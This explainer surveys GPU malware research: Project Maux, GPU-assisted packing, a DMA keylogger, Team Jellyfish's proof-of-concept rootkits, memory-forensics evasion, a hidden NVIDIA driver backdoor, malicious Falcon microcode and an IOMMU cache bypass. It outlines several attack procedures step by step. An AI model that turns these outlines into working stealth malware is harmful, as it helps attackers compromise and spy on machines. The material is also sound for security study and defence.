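# GPU-resident malware, rootkits and video BIOS tampering

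## What parts of a graphics card can hold malicious code?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs many calculations in parallel. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images, and people now also use them for scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and machine learning. GPU malware is malicious software that uses a GPU to do calculations, to hide code or data from security tools on the host computer, or (at least in principle) to stay on the card after someone wipes the host. Criminals have mined Bitcoin on other people's graphics cards since about 2011, and researchers have built more ambitious demonstrations. It is much less clear whether an attacker could plant lasting code in the card's firmware, the low-level software that controls the device.

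People who warn that malware can "live in the GPU" often conflate separate abilities that depend on different parts of the machine. In 2015 a group calling itself Team JellyFish published three demonstration programs, the best known of them named Jellyfish. SecurityWeek reported that the programs had shown GPU malware persisting through warm reboots, reading the host's memory and deleting its own files from the host after installation. McAfee Labs (2015) examined these claims with graphics engineers from Intel and concluded that "persistent", in the notes to one of the programs, described stored data, not running code. After the reboot, a program on the host had to start and retrieve the data from the card.

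The US standards agency NIST defines malware as software or firmware intended to do something unauthorised that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A rootkit is malware meant to hide itself or other malware on a compromised system. Under NIST's *rootkit* entry, the attacker already has root-level access, meaning full administrative control. Persistence is the ability of malicious code to survive an event that should remove it. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, includes restarts and changed passwords among such events. A claim of persistence is therefore vague unless it specifies which event the code survives.

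### What is on the card

A discrete GPU sits on its own card with its own memory, unlike an integrated GPU, which shares a chip or a board with the host's main processor (the CPU). The card plugs into a PCIe slot and exchanges commands and data with the host over a fast link. A driver on the host controls the card and runs with the privileges of the operating system's kernel. Ordinary programs reach the GPU by calling this driver.

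Most of the chip consists of compute cores. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how NVIDIA groups them into units that together run thousands of threads at once. The cores work on data in video memory, which is separate from the host's memory and loses its contents when the power is off.

A graphics card also has several small control processors, which handle power management, video decoding, start-up and switching the GPU between programs. NVIDIA calls its family of these processors Falcon. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, each Falcon has its own small memories for instructions and data, plus an engine for moving data to and from video memory and host memory. These processors run code called microcode. Other manufacturers have similar parts. For example, Open-IOV's *GPU Firmware* page lists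 embedded controllers with their own firmware inside Intel's GPUs.

The last part is a flash chip, which keeps its contents without power. It holds the video BIOS, the firmware image that starts and configures the card. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page, using an NVIDIA chip from the Ampere generation (2020) as its example, shows that the host CPU runs some of the image's code during boot and the card's control processors run the rest.

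### DMA and the IOMMU

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write the host's memory without the CPU copying the data. GPUs need it for speed. A host program registers a region of its own memory with the driver, the driver adds that region to the GPU's address tables, and code on the GPU can then use the region directly. The permission check is the weak point. Hardware checks every memory access by a program on the CPU, but Zhu and colleagues explain that for the GPU, the driver checks only once, in software, when it sets up the mapping. An attacker who gets around that check may be able to reach the memory of other programs or of the operating system's kernel. An attacker who controls one of the card's control processors may be able to do the same, since those processors can issue their own DMA requests.

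The IOMMU is host hardware that limits which memory a device can reach by DMA. The operating system keeps a table of permitted addresses for each device, and the IOMMU checks every access against it. It checks nothing when it is disabled or in "pass-through" mode. Zhu and colleagues listed several big Linux distributions that shipped with Intel's IOMMU disabled, including Ubuntu 15.04 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, though defaults from 2015 are a poor guide to how servers are configured today. They also found a way around an active IOMMU, which caches recently used table entries. Under one setting, a malicious entry stayed usable in the cache for more than a day on a nearly idle machine after they had erased it from the table. Planting the entry required control of the operating system's kernel. Even a perfect IOMMU would leave malicious code on the card and only restrict what the card can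 reach on the host.

### The places where code can sit

The simplest place for malicious code is an ordinary host program that uses the GPU. Bitcoin-mining trojans work this way, and SecurityWeek called them the most common GPU threat. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which someone hid a miner in the software of ESEA, a video-game service. The miner overloaded players' graphics cards until machines overheated and were damaged. In such cases, the malicious file is on the host's disk, where antivirus software normally looks.

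The host program sends the card a GPU program, which is code for the compute cores. (CUDA and OpenCL, the two best-known interfaces for writing such code, call it a "kernel", a term also used for the core of an operating system.) Users without special privileges can start GPU programs, but by default a GPU program can access only the memory that the driver has mapped for it.

That makes the driver an attractive target. Zhu and colleagues patched NVIDIA's driver in the host's memory while it was in use. Their attacker had to be able to load a module into the operating system's kernel, if only briefly, which already amounts to control of the machine. Afterwards, an unprivileged GPU program could map any page of host memory, and the researchers used this to raise a chosen process's privileges.

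Microcode is the next place, and the first that is inside the card but separate from the compute cores. The same researchers loaded altered microcode onto a Tesla C2075, an NVIDIA card from the old Fermi generation, again starting from brief kernel-level access. Their malicious code took up 4 KB of a control processor's 16 KB. It watched video memory for a trigger, with no host program left running, and then wrote to the host's memory by DMA. They carried out the full attack only with the open-source nouveau driver and its microcode. With NVIDIA's own microcode, they got no further than injecting simple code sequences. NVIDIA began to require signatures on Falcon code with its Maxwell generation, and Zhu and colleagues expected this to hinder or stop their attack.

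The flash chip can hold malicious code in two places. One is the option ROM, which the host CPU runs while the computer boots. Malicious code there would be stored on the card but execute on the host, before the operating system starts. The rest of the flash image holds microcode and data for the card's own use. According to the Linux kernel documentation, some of that microcode runs after a GPU reset and before any driver loads. Malicious code there would therefore run before the host's software, but it would have to pass the card's signature checks.

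Finally, the card has permanent or long-lived state that is not code. An eFuse is a bit in the chip that can be programmed only once. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed* describes the equivalent in Intel's chips, where the factory programs security fuses with values unique to each chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page describes changeable settings on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, such as error correction and confidential computing, whose stored values apply on later boots. The card keeps these values in an area called the InfoROM. A handful of fuses or settings could not hold a rootkit, but a changed value might weaken a later check and so let in code stored elsewhere.

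### A test for persistence

For each of these places one can ask whether the code survives seven events:

- exit of the host program that started it
- reload of the driver
- reset of the device
- a warm reboot, in which the computer restarts without losing power
- full removal of power
- reinstallation of the operating system
- moving the card to another machine

Surviving a later event does not imply surviving the earlier ones. A malicious file on the host's disk easily survives a power cut but hardly ever survives a reinstall, and it never moves with the card to another machine. A power cut destroys data in video memory, while a reinstall that involves only warm reboots might conceivably leave some of it in place. Device reset is the vaguest of the seven events. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* page warns that the recovery sequence depends on the GPU generation, the reset method,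 the platform firmware and the driver version, so "it survived a reset" could mean quite different things on two machines.

The table gives the result one would expect for each place, assuming that nothing on the host puts the code back.

| Place | Where the code or state is | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Host program | Host disk and host memory | Exit ends the running copy; a clean reinstall removes the file |
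| GPU program | Video memory and compute cores | Exit of the host program |
| Patched driver | Host memory, or host disk | Driver reload if the patch is only in memory; a clean reinstall if it is on disk |
| Microcode loaded by the driver | A control processor's own memory | Driver reload, which loads a fresh copy |
| Option ROM | Flash chip on the card | None of the seven |
| Rest of the flash image | Flash chip on the card | None of the seven |
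| Stored settings | InfoROM on the card | None of the seven |
| Fuses | The GPU chip itself | Nothing |

The assumption about the host matters because an attacker with a malicious file on the disk can reload altered microcode after every boot. The user would see an infection that keeps coming back, but only the file on the disk persists, and a reinstall would remove it. Code in the bottom four rows needs nothing on the host to persist. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) explains that firmware sits in nonvolatile memory, so it is still there when the device loses power. To remove malicious code from it, someone would have to write a clean image to the flash chip or replace the hardware.

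### A GPU program that ends with its host

The simplest case is a malicious GPU program that uses no special tricks. When a user opens an infected application, the application calls the driver, which copies the GPU program into video memory and starts it on the compute cores, where it might mine cryptocurrency. According to Zhu and colleagues, when the user closes the application, the driver normally terminates any GPU programs that belong to the process and reclaims their memory, so the code does not survive the first of the seven events.

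Data can remain in video memory after a process ends, however. Reclaiming memory means marking it as free, and Mittal and colleagues reported in 2018 that GPU hardware and drivers did not erase it. They describe an experiment in which one process filled blocks of video memory and ended. A second process then requested the same amount of memory, copied its contents and found the first process's data intact. This leak also explains how a demonstration could store data on a card and collect it later. But no core executes the leftover bytes until some program on the host finds them and starts them again, and that program has to survive by its own means.

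### Running, hiding and persisting

The weakest finding by far in a report of "GPU malware" is that the code runs on the GPU, because mining trojans and every video game also run there.

The claim that GPU malware can hide is stronger, and there is decent evidence for it. The CPU does not monitor a GPU program once it has launched, and Mittal and colleagues note that antivirus tools cannot inspect the closed-source instruction format. Hiding also gives an attacker who can already load a kernel module, as in the attacks by Zhu and colleagues, a reason to use the GPU, because security tools search the host for signs of such a compromise but hardly any search the card. When Zhu and colleagues looked for their own altered microcode in the memory regions that the card exposes to the host, they found no trace of it. The one forensic tool they could find for dumping GPU memory missed it too. This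 code was still fragile by the test above, since the driver loads new microcode each time it initialises the GPU. McAfee Labs was more sceptical about hiding in general, and argued that the host-side steps of an attack leave traces that security products can catch.

For someone who buys a used card or rents a server after another customer, the most important question is whether malware can persist in the card's firmware. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) entry on component firmware treats this as an established technique for devices in general, one that can survive re-imaging a disk and evade checks by host software. Its two real examples are the Equation group, which could overwrite the firmware of certain hard drives, and the malware Cyclops Blink, which patched firmware updates for WatchGuard network devices. The entry lists no case involving a graphics card, but this is only weak evidence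 of safety, because the catalogue depends on public reports and few people have had the tools to look.

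## How did Jellyfish and earlier GPU malware work?

Researchers have demonstrated malware on graphics cards since about 2008. In almost every case, the malicious program runs on the host and uses the GPU for only one job, such as decrypting code or storing stolen keystrokes. The earliest project differs because its attack started in the firmware of a network card and used the graphics card to run a server.

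### Project Maux

In 2008 Arrigo Triulzi, an independent security researcher, was rewriting the firmware of network cards. These cards have their own small processors and typically keep their firmware in flash memory. Edge (2008), who covered the work for the Linux news site LWN, warned that an attacker could use altered firmware to do anything from permanently disabling a card to taking over its functions completely.

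Triulzi targeted a firewall, a computer that filters traffic between two networks. A packet normally arrives on the outer network card, passes through the operating system, which applies the filtering rules, and leaves on the inner card. With Triulzi's firmware on both cards, the outer card could send chosen packets straight to the inner one over the PCI bus, which connects expansion cards, bypassing the operating system. *Exploiting network card firmware*, a mailing-list post by Adam, quotes Triulzi as saying that this "Jedi Packet Trick" got past several firewall products because none of them checked transfers between cards.

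The project later expanded to include the graphics card. Triulzi presented "Project Maux Mk.II" at the PacSec conference in 2008, but the clearest account of the GPU's role is Thinkst's summary of a later talk, *The Jedi Packet Trick Takes Over The Deathstar* (2010). The firewall in that talk had two Broadcom network cards and an NVIDIA graphics card. Triulzi took over the outer network card through a feature that accepted firmware updates from the network, probably a leftover from factory testing. From there he crossed the PCI bus, installed an SSH server (a program for encrypted remote login) on the graphics card, and moved on to the inner network card. Triulzi presumably used the graphics card because it has far more memory and computing power than a network card.

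The attacker needed no account on the firewall, only the ability to send packets to a network card with the vulnerable feature. The network-card half of the attack is believable because *Closer to metal* (Delugré, 2011) describes reverse engineering the firmware of a Broadcom card and writing a replacement. There is less evidence for the GPU half, mainly short accounts of Triulzi's talks. It is also unclear whether the SSH server was stored permanently. If it was in video memory, a power cut would have erased it, and the network card would have had to install it again.

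### Decrypting malware on the GPU

Antivirus programs look for known malicious code, so malware authors often "pack" theirs by encrypting or compressing it and attaching a short routine that restores it when the program starts. *GPU-Assisted Malware* (Vasiliadis, Polychronakis and Ioannidis, 2010) moved this routine to the GPU. The paper's program sets aside a block of host memory that both the CPU and the GPU can access, and copies the encrypted code into it. A GPU program decrypts the code in place, and the CPU then runs the result. The only readable CPU code in the original file is a few instructions that copy the data and start the GPU program.

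This hindered the analysis tools of the time. Some tools unpacked malware by stepping through it one instruction at a time, but they could process only CPU instructions. Others ran each sample in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose simulated graphics card could not run GPU programs, so the sample would not run. For the same reason, the malware would not have worked on victims' virtual machines. The researchers also argued that an attacker could choose encryption so heavy that a GPU could undo it quickly but a scanner on the CPU could not. They did not demonstrate this; their prototype used XOR with a random key, a very simple scheme that a CPU undoes just as easily.

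Once the GPU has finished unpacking, the whole malicious program is decrypted in host memory, where a scanner or an analyst can copy it. Vasiliadis and his co-authors addressed this with run-time polymorphism, in which malware keeps changing its own code as it runs. They encrypted each function separately. The GPU decrypts a function just before the CPU runs it and encrypts it again when it finishes, optionally with a new random key. Very little of the code is readable at any moment, and the encrypted part keeps changing. The keys stay in GPU memory that the CPU cannot access, which defeats tools that extract keys from a running process. The researchers conceded that a determined analyst could still recover everything, but more slowly.

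Neither technique requires administrator rights, but they don't help the malware survive a reboot, and all the malicious work still happens on the CPU. The researchers considered malware that runs on the GPU alone, with no host process, and called it "quite unrealistic right now". GPUs in 2010 could run only one task at a time, so a malicious program that never stopped would have kept the card from drawing the screen.

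### A keylogger that reads the keyboard by DMA

The same three researchers, working with others, next demonstrated a keylogger, which is malware that records what a user types. Keyloggers that run in the operating system's kernel usually insert their own code into the functions that handle keystrokes, and integrity checkers look for such changes. *You Can Type, but You Can’t Hide* (Ladakis, Koromilas and colleagues, 2013) describes a keylogger designed to avoid making such changes.

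On Linux, the driver for a USB keyboard keeps the keys that the user is currently pressing in an eight-byte buffer in host memory. A GPU that reads those eight bytes often enough can record everything. The obstacle is that a GPU program can reach only memory that belongs to the host process that started it, and the keyboard buffer belongs to the kernel. The researchers got around this as follows:

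1. A module that the attacker has loaded into the kernel searches memory for the keyboard's data structure. On the 32-bit system they tested, this took about 3.2 seconds at worst.
2. An ordinary process, the "controller", asks for a dummy page of memory. The module edits the controller's page table, which translates the program's addresses into physical ones, so that the dummy page points to the page containing the keyboard buffer.
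3. The controller shares this page with the GPU. The driver allows it, because the page appears to belong to the controller.
4. The controller gives up the page, and the module removes itself. The GPU can still read the buffer, because it uses the physical address.

The flaw is the driver's one-time permission check, described in the previous section.

The controller started a very short GPU program every 90 milliseconds to check the buffer. A program that ran continuously would have frozen the display, because nothing could interrupt a running GPU program on the cards of the time. A fast typist holds each key down for around 100 milliseconds, so an interval just below that should catch every key press. The GPU translated the raw key codes into characters, stored them in video memory, and could search them for credit card numbers.

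Ladakis and colleagues measured a load of about 0.1% of the CPU's time and reported 5 × 10⁻⁵ % of the GPU's. The GPU figure is probably a fraction mislabeled as a percentage. Each read took about 0.005 milliseconds out of every 90, which is a fraction of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.006%. Either way, nobody would notice the load on a monitoring tool.

The paper acknowledges two limitations. The attacker needs administrator rights once, to load the module, and the controller has to keep running on the CPU because the GPU cannot start its own programs. The researchers' controller was under 4 KB, and an attacker could hide it by injecting it into a legitimate process. The design has a further weakness, which is that the keyboard buffer moves after every reboot and whenever someone unplugs and reconnects the keyboard. The GPU would then be monitoring the wrong address, and the keylogger would stop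 working until the kernel module was run on the host again.

### What Team Jellyfish released

In May 2015 the anonymous developers of Team Jellyfish drew far more attention than any of the academic work. They had posted two Linux programs on GitHub, the Jellyfish rootkit and a keylogger called Demon. Help Net Security's *GPU-based malware is real, say developers of PoC rootkit and keylogger* attributed the sudden interest to an Ars Technica article. A Windows program, WIN_JELLY, followed within days.

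The original Jellyfish readme, reproduced in *GPU-based malware, the evolution of rootkits and keyloggers* (Paganini, 2015), describes a "userland" rootkit, one that runs like an ordinary program, outside the kernel. It combined OpenCL with LD_PRELOAD, a technique borrowed from an earlier Linux rootkit called Jynx.

LD_PRELOAD is a Linux setting that loads a chosen library (a file of shared functions) into a program before the usual ones. It has legitimate uses, such as debugging. If the chosen library has its own version of a standard function, the program calls that version instead of the real one. A rootkit can use this to hide files from a user who lists a folder. Its version of the listing function can call the real one, remove the attacker's files from the result and return the rest. All of this happens on the CPU, and the kernel still has a record of the files.

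Jellyfish used OpenCL to store data in video memory and do small calculations on the GPU, such as XOR. In the readme, the developers told users to enter the address of a server from which to monitor the "gpu client". They also promised a later feature that would leave data on the card until the server sent a special packet, apparently to hide the data until the attacker asked for it. Jellyfish needed OpenCL drivers and an AMD or NVIDIA card, though the developers thought Intel graphics would work through AMD's development kit.

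The readme also listed the advantages of GPU memory for malware:

- nobody had published tools for analysing GPU malware
- the GPU could "snoop" on host memory by DMA
- the GPU was fast at simple mathematics
- malicious memory stayed inside the GPU after shutdown

If "shutdown" means turning the power off, the last item is wrong, because video memory loses its contents without power. When McAfee Labs quoted the project page that August, the item read "Persistence across warm reboots", a much weaker claim. The developers may have changed the wording because they noticed the problem.

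Demon was supposed to put the 2013 keylogger paper into practice, "plus a little more", though Team Jellyfish had no connection to the researchers. According to the feature list that McAfee Labs quoted, a kernel module located the keyboard buffer and then deleted itself. The buffer's contents went into a file on the host, and OpenCL code moved them into the GPU and deleted the file. If that list is accurate, Demon did less than the paper it came from. Ladakis and colleagues had the GPU read the keyboard directly, whereas Demon seems to have captured keystrokes on the host and used the GPU only to store them. It is also unclear from the list what would keep capturing keystrokes once the module was gone. SecurityWeek's *PoC Linux Rootkit Uses GPU to Evade Detection* reports that the developers hid Demon by code injection, running it inside another program's process, and not by LD_PRELOAD.

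The developers described WIN_JELLY as a remote access tool, a kind of malware that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. It required Windows, an NVIDIA card and the CUDA drivers. A surviving copy of the project page, Team Jellyfish's *WIN_JELLY*, says the project "demonstrates persistent executable code storage in gpu" and that a host program can map the code back into its own memory after a reboot, but it lists no remote-access functions. The team said it used the word "trojan" because of what the concept could do, and invited readers to use the code to hide their own trojans. The page therefore describes a way to hide other malware. CIO's *GPU malware can also affect Windows PCs, possibly Macs* also noted that the developers had not described WIN_JELLY's features in detail.

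None of this was finished, as the developers acknowledged. They wrote that Jellyfish "is not complete", apologised for a buggy beta and explained that they were still "circling around ideas and pseudo code". They wanted to make people aware that GPU malware was real. They also announced a Mac version and a detection tool, JellyScan. The page for one surviving copy of the Mac project, Team Jellyfish's *MAC_JELLY*, shows little more than the word "test".

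Some press coverage greatly overstated what the developers had released. CIO's *New Linux rootkit leverages GPUs for stealth* said that Jellyfish, unlike Bitcoin-mining malware, ran completely on the GPU. Part of Jellyfish had to run on the host, because it used LD_PRELOAD, which works only on host programs.

### Do the stealth claims hold up?

McAfee Labs, then part of Intel, based its August 2015 analysis on how GPUs, drivers and operating systems work. It did not report testing the code against actual security products.

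It found that the memory-snooping claim was true only with help from the kernel. An unprivileged process can share only the pages in its own address space with the GPU. To expose the operating system's memory, the attacker needs "ring 0" access, the CPU's most privileged level, and has to get past the kernel's protections. This is a serious problem for Jellyfish in particular, because its readme describes a user-mode program. Without a kernel component, its GPU code could read only the memory of processes that had loaded the rootkit's library, which the library could already read from the CPU. The DMA claim is more believable for Demon, which did have a kernel module.

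The developers also suggested that the malware could delete its files from the host once it was running on the GPU. McAfee Labs agreed that an attacker could delete the files, including the kernel driver and the parent program, but expected the orphaned GPU program to trigger Timeout Detection and Recovery on Windows, which resets a graphics card when it stops responding. The default limit is two seconds. An attacker could raise it, but Microsoft recommends doing so only for testing and debugging, so the changed setting would itself be a clue. A long-running GPU program would also freeze the desktop, on both Windows and Linux. To avoid these problems, the attacker would have to leave at least a small process running on the host, as Ladakis and colleagues had already done.

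In 2015, McAfee Labs acknowledged in passing that the operating system might lose access to a GPU without anyone noticing if the machine had several GPUs or no screen attached. Such machines were unusual then, but the servers in today's AI data centres generally fit this description.

The two-second limit does not affect WIN_JELLY's storage trick, because code that isn't running cannot hang the card. Code stored in video memory might sometimes survive a warm reboot if nothing overwrites it. But a host program must still start automatically and fetch that code, which means the attacker already has persistent malware on the host's disk. Using the GPU for storage means the disk needs to hold only a small loader, so a disk scan won't find the main malicious code.

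So some traces remain on the host in each case:

- a parent process, for as long as GPU code has to run
- a kernel module or driver, at least briefly, if the malware reads memory outside its own process
- a changed timeout setting on Windows, if the attacker tries to do without the parent process
- a program that starts with the computer, if the malware is to return after a reboot

Jellyfish would leave another trace, which McAfee Labs did not discuss. The LD_PRELOAD setting has to point to the location from which Linux loads the rootkit's library. A defender who checks that setting with a tool the rootkit has not tampered with can find the library without any knowledge of GPUs.

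McAfee Labs' confidence that security products would detect these traces is the weaker part of its rebuttal. McAfee sold such products, and a 4 KB controller inside a legitimate process is hard to spot. McAfee Labs itself accepted that moving code to the GPU leaves host-based defences less to inspect, and that an infection might go unnoticed for longer. Its argument about kernel access is stronger. McAfee Labs compared GPU malware to the Windows kernel rootkits of about ten years earlier, which also depended on privileged code. Microsoft had since added driver-signing rules, Secure Boot and other protections, which make it harder to install GPU malware that needs kernel access.

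### Is "GPU rootkit" the right name?

Jellyfish was only partly a GPU rootkit. It counts as a rootkit in the broad sense because its purpose was to hide malicious components on a compromised machine. (NIST's stricter definition assumes that the attacker already has root access, which LD_PRELOAD does not always require.) But LD_PRELOAD did the hiding, and it works just as well on a computer with no graphics card. The GPU provided storage that scanners did not check and some fast arithmetic. "Linux rootkit that stores data on the GPU" would be a fairer description, though even that overstates what the unfinished beta was. Once someone removes the library and restarts the machine, nothing is left to run the rootkit, even if data remains in video memory. None of the three project descriptions mentions the card's firmware.

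Malware authors still use the host half of the design. VoidLink, a Linux malware framework that came to light in January 2026, includes LD_PRELOAD rootkits, kernel modules and eBPF programs (small programs that run inside the kernel), according to Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*. All of these components hide on the host.

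## Can malicious code keep running on a GPU after its host program ends?

Malicious code can keep running on a GPU after its host program ends, at least on the older hardware and drivers that researchers have tested. One team did this in 2015 with an ordinary GPU program on Intel graphics, and another did it in 2017 with altered microcode on an NVIDIA card. Both teams needed brief control of the operating system's kernel, and neither showed the code surviving a reboot.

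Earlier GPU malware depended on a helper process on the CPU. The 2013 keylogger, for example, stopped working if its controller process exited. Helpers also made the malware easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues point out that the 2010 GPU unpacker needed a block of host memory that was writable, executable and accessible to the GPU at the same time, an unusual combination. The keylogger's controller briefly had a page of kernel memory in its address space, which no ordinary process should have. Some rootkit detectors search for such irregularities.

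### Hiding from a memory analyst

After a break-in, an investigator may copy the memory of the running machine and search the copy for malicious processes and code. Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani (2015), in *The Impact of GPU-Assisted Malware on Memory Forensics*, examined how well this works when part of the malware runs on a GPU. They wanted to know whether an analyst could still answer three questions:

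- which processes are using the GPU
- what code they are running on it
- which parts of the host's memory that code can reach

The usual Linux tools copy only the memory that the operating system marks as system RAM. They skip the areas reserved for devices, because reading those can crash the machine.

The team worked on an Intel Haswell processor with an integrated GPU. This kind of GPU uses part of the host's memory, including a reserved area that the usual tools miss. The study excluded modified firmware, so all the malicious code ran as GPU programs on the compute cores. The team tried four ways of hiding this code.

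Unlimited execution removes the time limit on GPU programs. Intel's Linux driver had a watchdog that killed any GPU program that ran for too long, but an administrator could turn it off with a driver setting. Malware could then submit a GPU program once, instead of needing a process to keep resubmitting a short one. Turning off the watchdog does not by itself hide the malware.

To demonstrate process-less execution, the researchers started a GPU program that looped forever and then killed the host process that had launched it. The process disappeared from the operating system's list, but the GPU program kept increasing a number in the memory of an unrelated process, which showed that it was still running. The driver still had the GPU program's memory buffers and a record of the program, called its context. A careful analyst could therefore find the orphaned program, but could not tell which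 process had started it.

The team achieved context-less execution by loading a kernel module that removed the context from the driver's list and overwrote it with zeros. The GPU program kept running, but removing the context also freed its buffers, so the method was safe only while no other program was using the GPU.

The fourth technique, inconsistent memory mapping, exploits the separate page tables that the CPU and the GPU use to translate addresses. The driver normally keeps the two consistent. In the experiment, a malicious program requested a harmless buffer of 1,024 bytes, and a kernel module changed the GPU's entry for that buffer to point to another process's data. The CPU's entry didn't change, so an analyst looking at the host's tables would see only the harmless buffer. The GPU could also write to pages marked read-only, and the team used this to alter the code of a running program.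 The 2013 keylogger had edited the CPU's page table instead, which is where a rootkit detector would look.

The table summarises what Balzarotti and colleagues found. "Hidden" means an analyst could not answer the question from a normal copy of the host's memory.

| Technique | Access needed | Which process? | Which code? | Which memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | Ordinary user | Operating system's records | Driver's records | Operating system's records |
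| Unlimited execution | Administrator | Operating system's records | Driver's records | Operating system's records |
| Process-less execution | Administrator | Hidden | Driver's records | Driver's records |
| Inconsistent mapping | Administrator, plus knowledge of the driver's internals | Operating system's records | Driver's records | Hidden |
| Context-less execution | Administrator, plus knowledge of the driver's internals | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

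The row for process-less execution makes the technique look a little easier than it was in the demonstration. Killing the host process requires no knowledge of the driver, but the team also used an inconsistent mapping to reach the other process's memory. Without that mapping, the orphaned program could presumably still calculate, but it could not read anything outside its own buffers.

The paper also says that malware can "leave no trace in the OS memory", which is a slight overstatement. Context-less execution only makes sense with the watchdog off, and the driver keeps that setting in host memory. The paper lists the setting as something an analyst should check.

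The display would still freeze, as with any long-running GPU program of the time, except on remotely managed servers and on laptops that use a second GPU for graphics.

### Does the Intel technique still work?

The exact method from 2015 probably fails on newer Linux systems. In October 2019, Wilson (*drm/i915/gem*) changed Intel's driver so that, if the watchdog is off, closing a program's context cancels any work the program has left on the GPU. The context also closes when the process dies. The driver first tries to interrupt the work and, if that fails, resets the part of the GPU running it.

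The change was a response to problems with long computations, not malware. People running them had been following advice to turn off the watchdog, and their unfinished work could then stay on the GPU after the process ended. Wilson described the original aim as closing "the process termination hole".

The 2019 patch checked the watchdog only when a context closed, so an attacker might have killed the process first and then turned off the watchdog. A follow-up for Linux 5.10, which Wilson (2020) describes in *drm/i915*, handled this case by cancelling outstanding work when someone turns off the watchdog.

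GPU work can still legitimately outlive its process, for example when a program queues some drawing, hands the result to the display server and exits. Since the 2020 patch, such work may continue only if the driver keeps checking it for hangs or if other work can interrupt it. An endless GPU program that always yields to other work might satisfy that rule. An attacker with kernel access could also remove the new checks from the driver, though this would leave altered code in host memory.

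All of this concerns Intel's integrated graphics. Balzarotti and his co-authors expected cards with their own memory to be harder to analyze, because the card might hold some of the records that Intel's driver keeps on the host. Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024), in *A step in a new direction*, presented what they called the first memory-forensics tools for GPUs, which search the host's memory for the records of NVIDIA's Linux driver. They left copying video memory to future work.

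### A back door in NVIDIA's driver

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker briefly gains kernel access, perhaps by exploiting a bug in the kernel or in the way it loads modules, and afterwards can run only unprivileged programs. While the attacker has kernel access, they try to leave something on the machine that will restore it later.

Their first attack patches NVIDIA's driver in the host's memory. Most of that driver was closed-source, but NVIDIA shipped the functions that control memory mapping in an open-source wrapper, which the user's machine compiled during installation. This made it easier to find the right place to change. The malicious module found the loaded driver, overwrote a few of its instructions and unloaded itself. Patching the driver while it was in use avoided unloading it, which someone could easily notice.

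The patched driver behaves normally until it receives a secret signal, in this case a series of permitted but faulty requests to share memory with the GPU, which an ordinary driver would reject as mistakes. The patched driver then treats the next request as a hidden command and gives the GPU access to whichever page of host memory the attacker has named, skipping the usual permission check. Besides the GPU program that raised a process's privileges, the researchers wrote one that used the back door to overwrite a process's code to change its behavior.

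This improves on the keylogger because the attacker no longer has to keep one particular process alive. If the process exits, the attacker can start another, send the signal again and map any page. But a host process still has to run whenever the GPU program does, and the lasting part of the attack is in the host's memory. A tool that checks the kernel's code for changes might find it. The attacker could restore the original driver code to avoid this, but would then lose the back door.

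### Malicious microcode

The second attack needs no host process once it is in place. It puts the malicious code on one of the Falcon control processors in a Tesla C2075 card. The researchers chose the processor that coordinates switching between programs because it had more memory than similar ones and the Linux kernel already included open-source microcode for it. The attack has three phases.

1. **Launch.** While the attacker still has kernel access, a module loads the altered microcode onto the Falcon. The new version combines about 3 KB of original microcode with 4 KB of attack code, and the processor has room for 16 KB. It continues to do the original job.
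2. **Monitor.** The microcode regularly reads a few locations in video memory and looks for a trigger, a random-looking string of bytes.
3. **Execute.** When it finds the trigger, it writes to the host's memory by DMA. In the demonstration, it changed the credentials of a command shell that was already running, which gave the shell higher privileges.

To send the trigger, the attacker runs an unprivileged GPU program that fills 3 GB of video memory with copies of the string. The Falcon is slow (this one ran at 270 MHz), so the microcode checks only five locations and relies on at least one of them containing the string. It recognised the trigger in all ten trials. Ten trials are too few to rule out occasional failures, but the attacker could run the program again if one occurred.

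The attacker therefore still needs some way to run an ordinary program on the machine at the moment of attack.

The difficult part was keeping the card working normally. The Falcon's usual tasks are short, and when the added code took too long, graphics slowed down or the GPU locked up. The researchers split the attack into small pieces and used a timer to run them one after another. After some tuning, a simple 3D test program ran at the same frame rate as before, and they noticed no effect on ordinary desktop use.

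The claim of stealth has two weak points. First, Zhu and colleagues loaded the microcode by reloading the GPU driver, which a defender watching at that moment might notice. Their other attack was designed to avoid this kind of disruption. Second, the host can read the Falcon's memory through an interface, so a tool could in principle copy the microcode and compare it with a clean version, though the researchers knew of no tool that did this.

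### Hijacking a GPU program that is already running

The same paper describes a third possibility, which the researchers developed while testing PixelVault, a proposal to keep encryption keys safe inside a GPU program that never stops. PixelVault's designers had assumed that nobody could replace the code of a running GPU program if it was small enough to fit in the GPU's instruction cache, because the cores would keep using the cached copy even if the copy in video memory changed.

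Zhu and colleagues tested this with a program that added matrices. A second process took 3.1 seconds to find the program's instructions in video memory, then replaced the additions with subtractions. The program's results changed if its main loop was larger than 32 KB. With a smaller loop, the new code didn't run until the researchers cleared the cache through the card's control registers.

Malware could perhaps use this to avoid needing its own helper. An attacker with access to those registers could insert malicious code into somebody else's long-running GPU program, and an analyst listing the processes that use the GPU would see only the legitimate one. The researchers did not build such malware, and the code would still end when the host program did.

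### Getting past the IOMMU

The driver and microcode attacks work when the IOMMU is inactive, which was common at the time. Administrators had to turn it off to allow direct transfers between NVIDIA GPUs, which machines with several GPUs need for speed.

When the IOMMU is active, the attack relies on the IOMMU's cache, which the operating system has to clear separately from the table of permitted addresses. By default, Linux used a "deferred" mode, which emptied the whole cache after 250 removals from the table or ten milliseconds, whichever came first. In "strict" mode, Linux cleared only the entry it had just removed, and did so immediately.

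The attack needs strict mode, which people considered the safer of the two. The malicious module writes an entry into the table, has the GPU use it once so that the IOMMU caches it, and then erases it from the table without clearing the cache. In strict mode, the cached copy stays until other entries push it out, whereas in deferred mode the next routine clearing would delete it within milliseconds. If a machine is in deferred mode, the attacker can switch it to strict mode by changing one kernel variable, and the new value looks like an ordinary administrator's choice.

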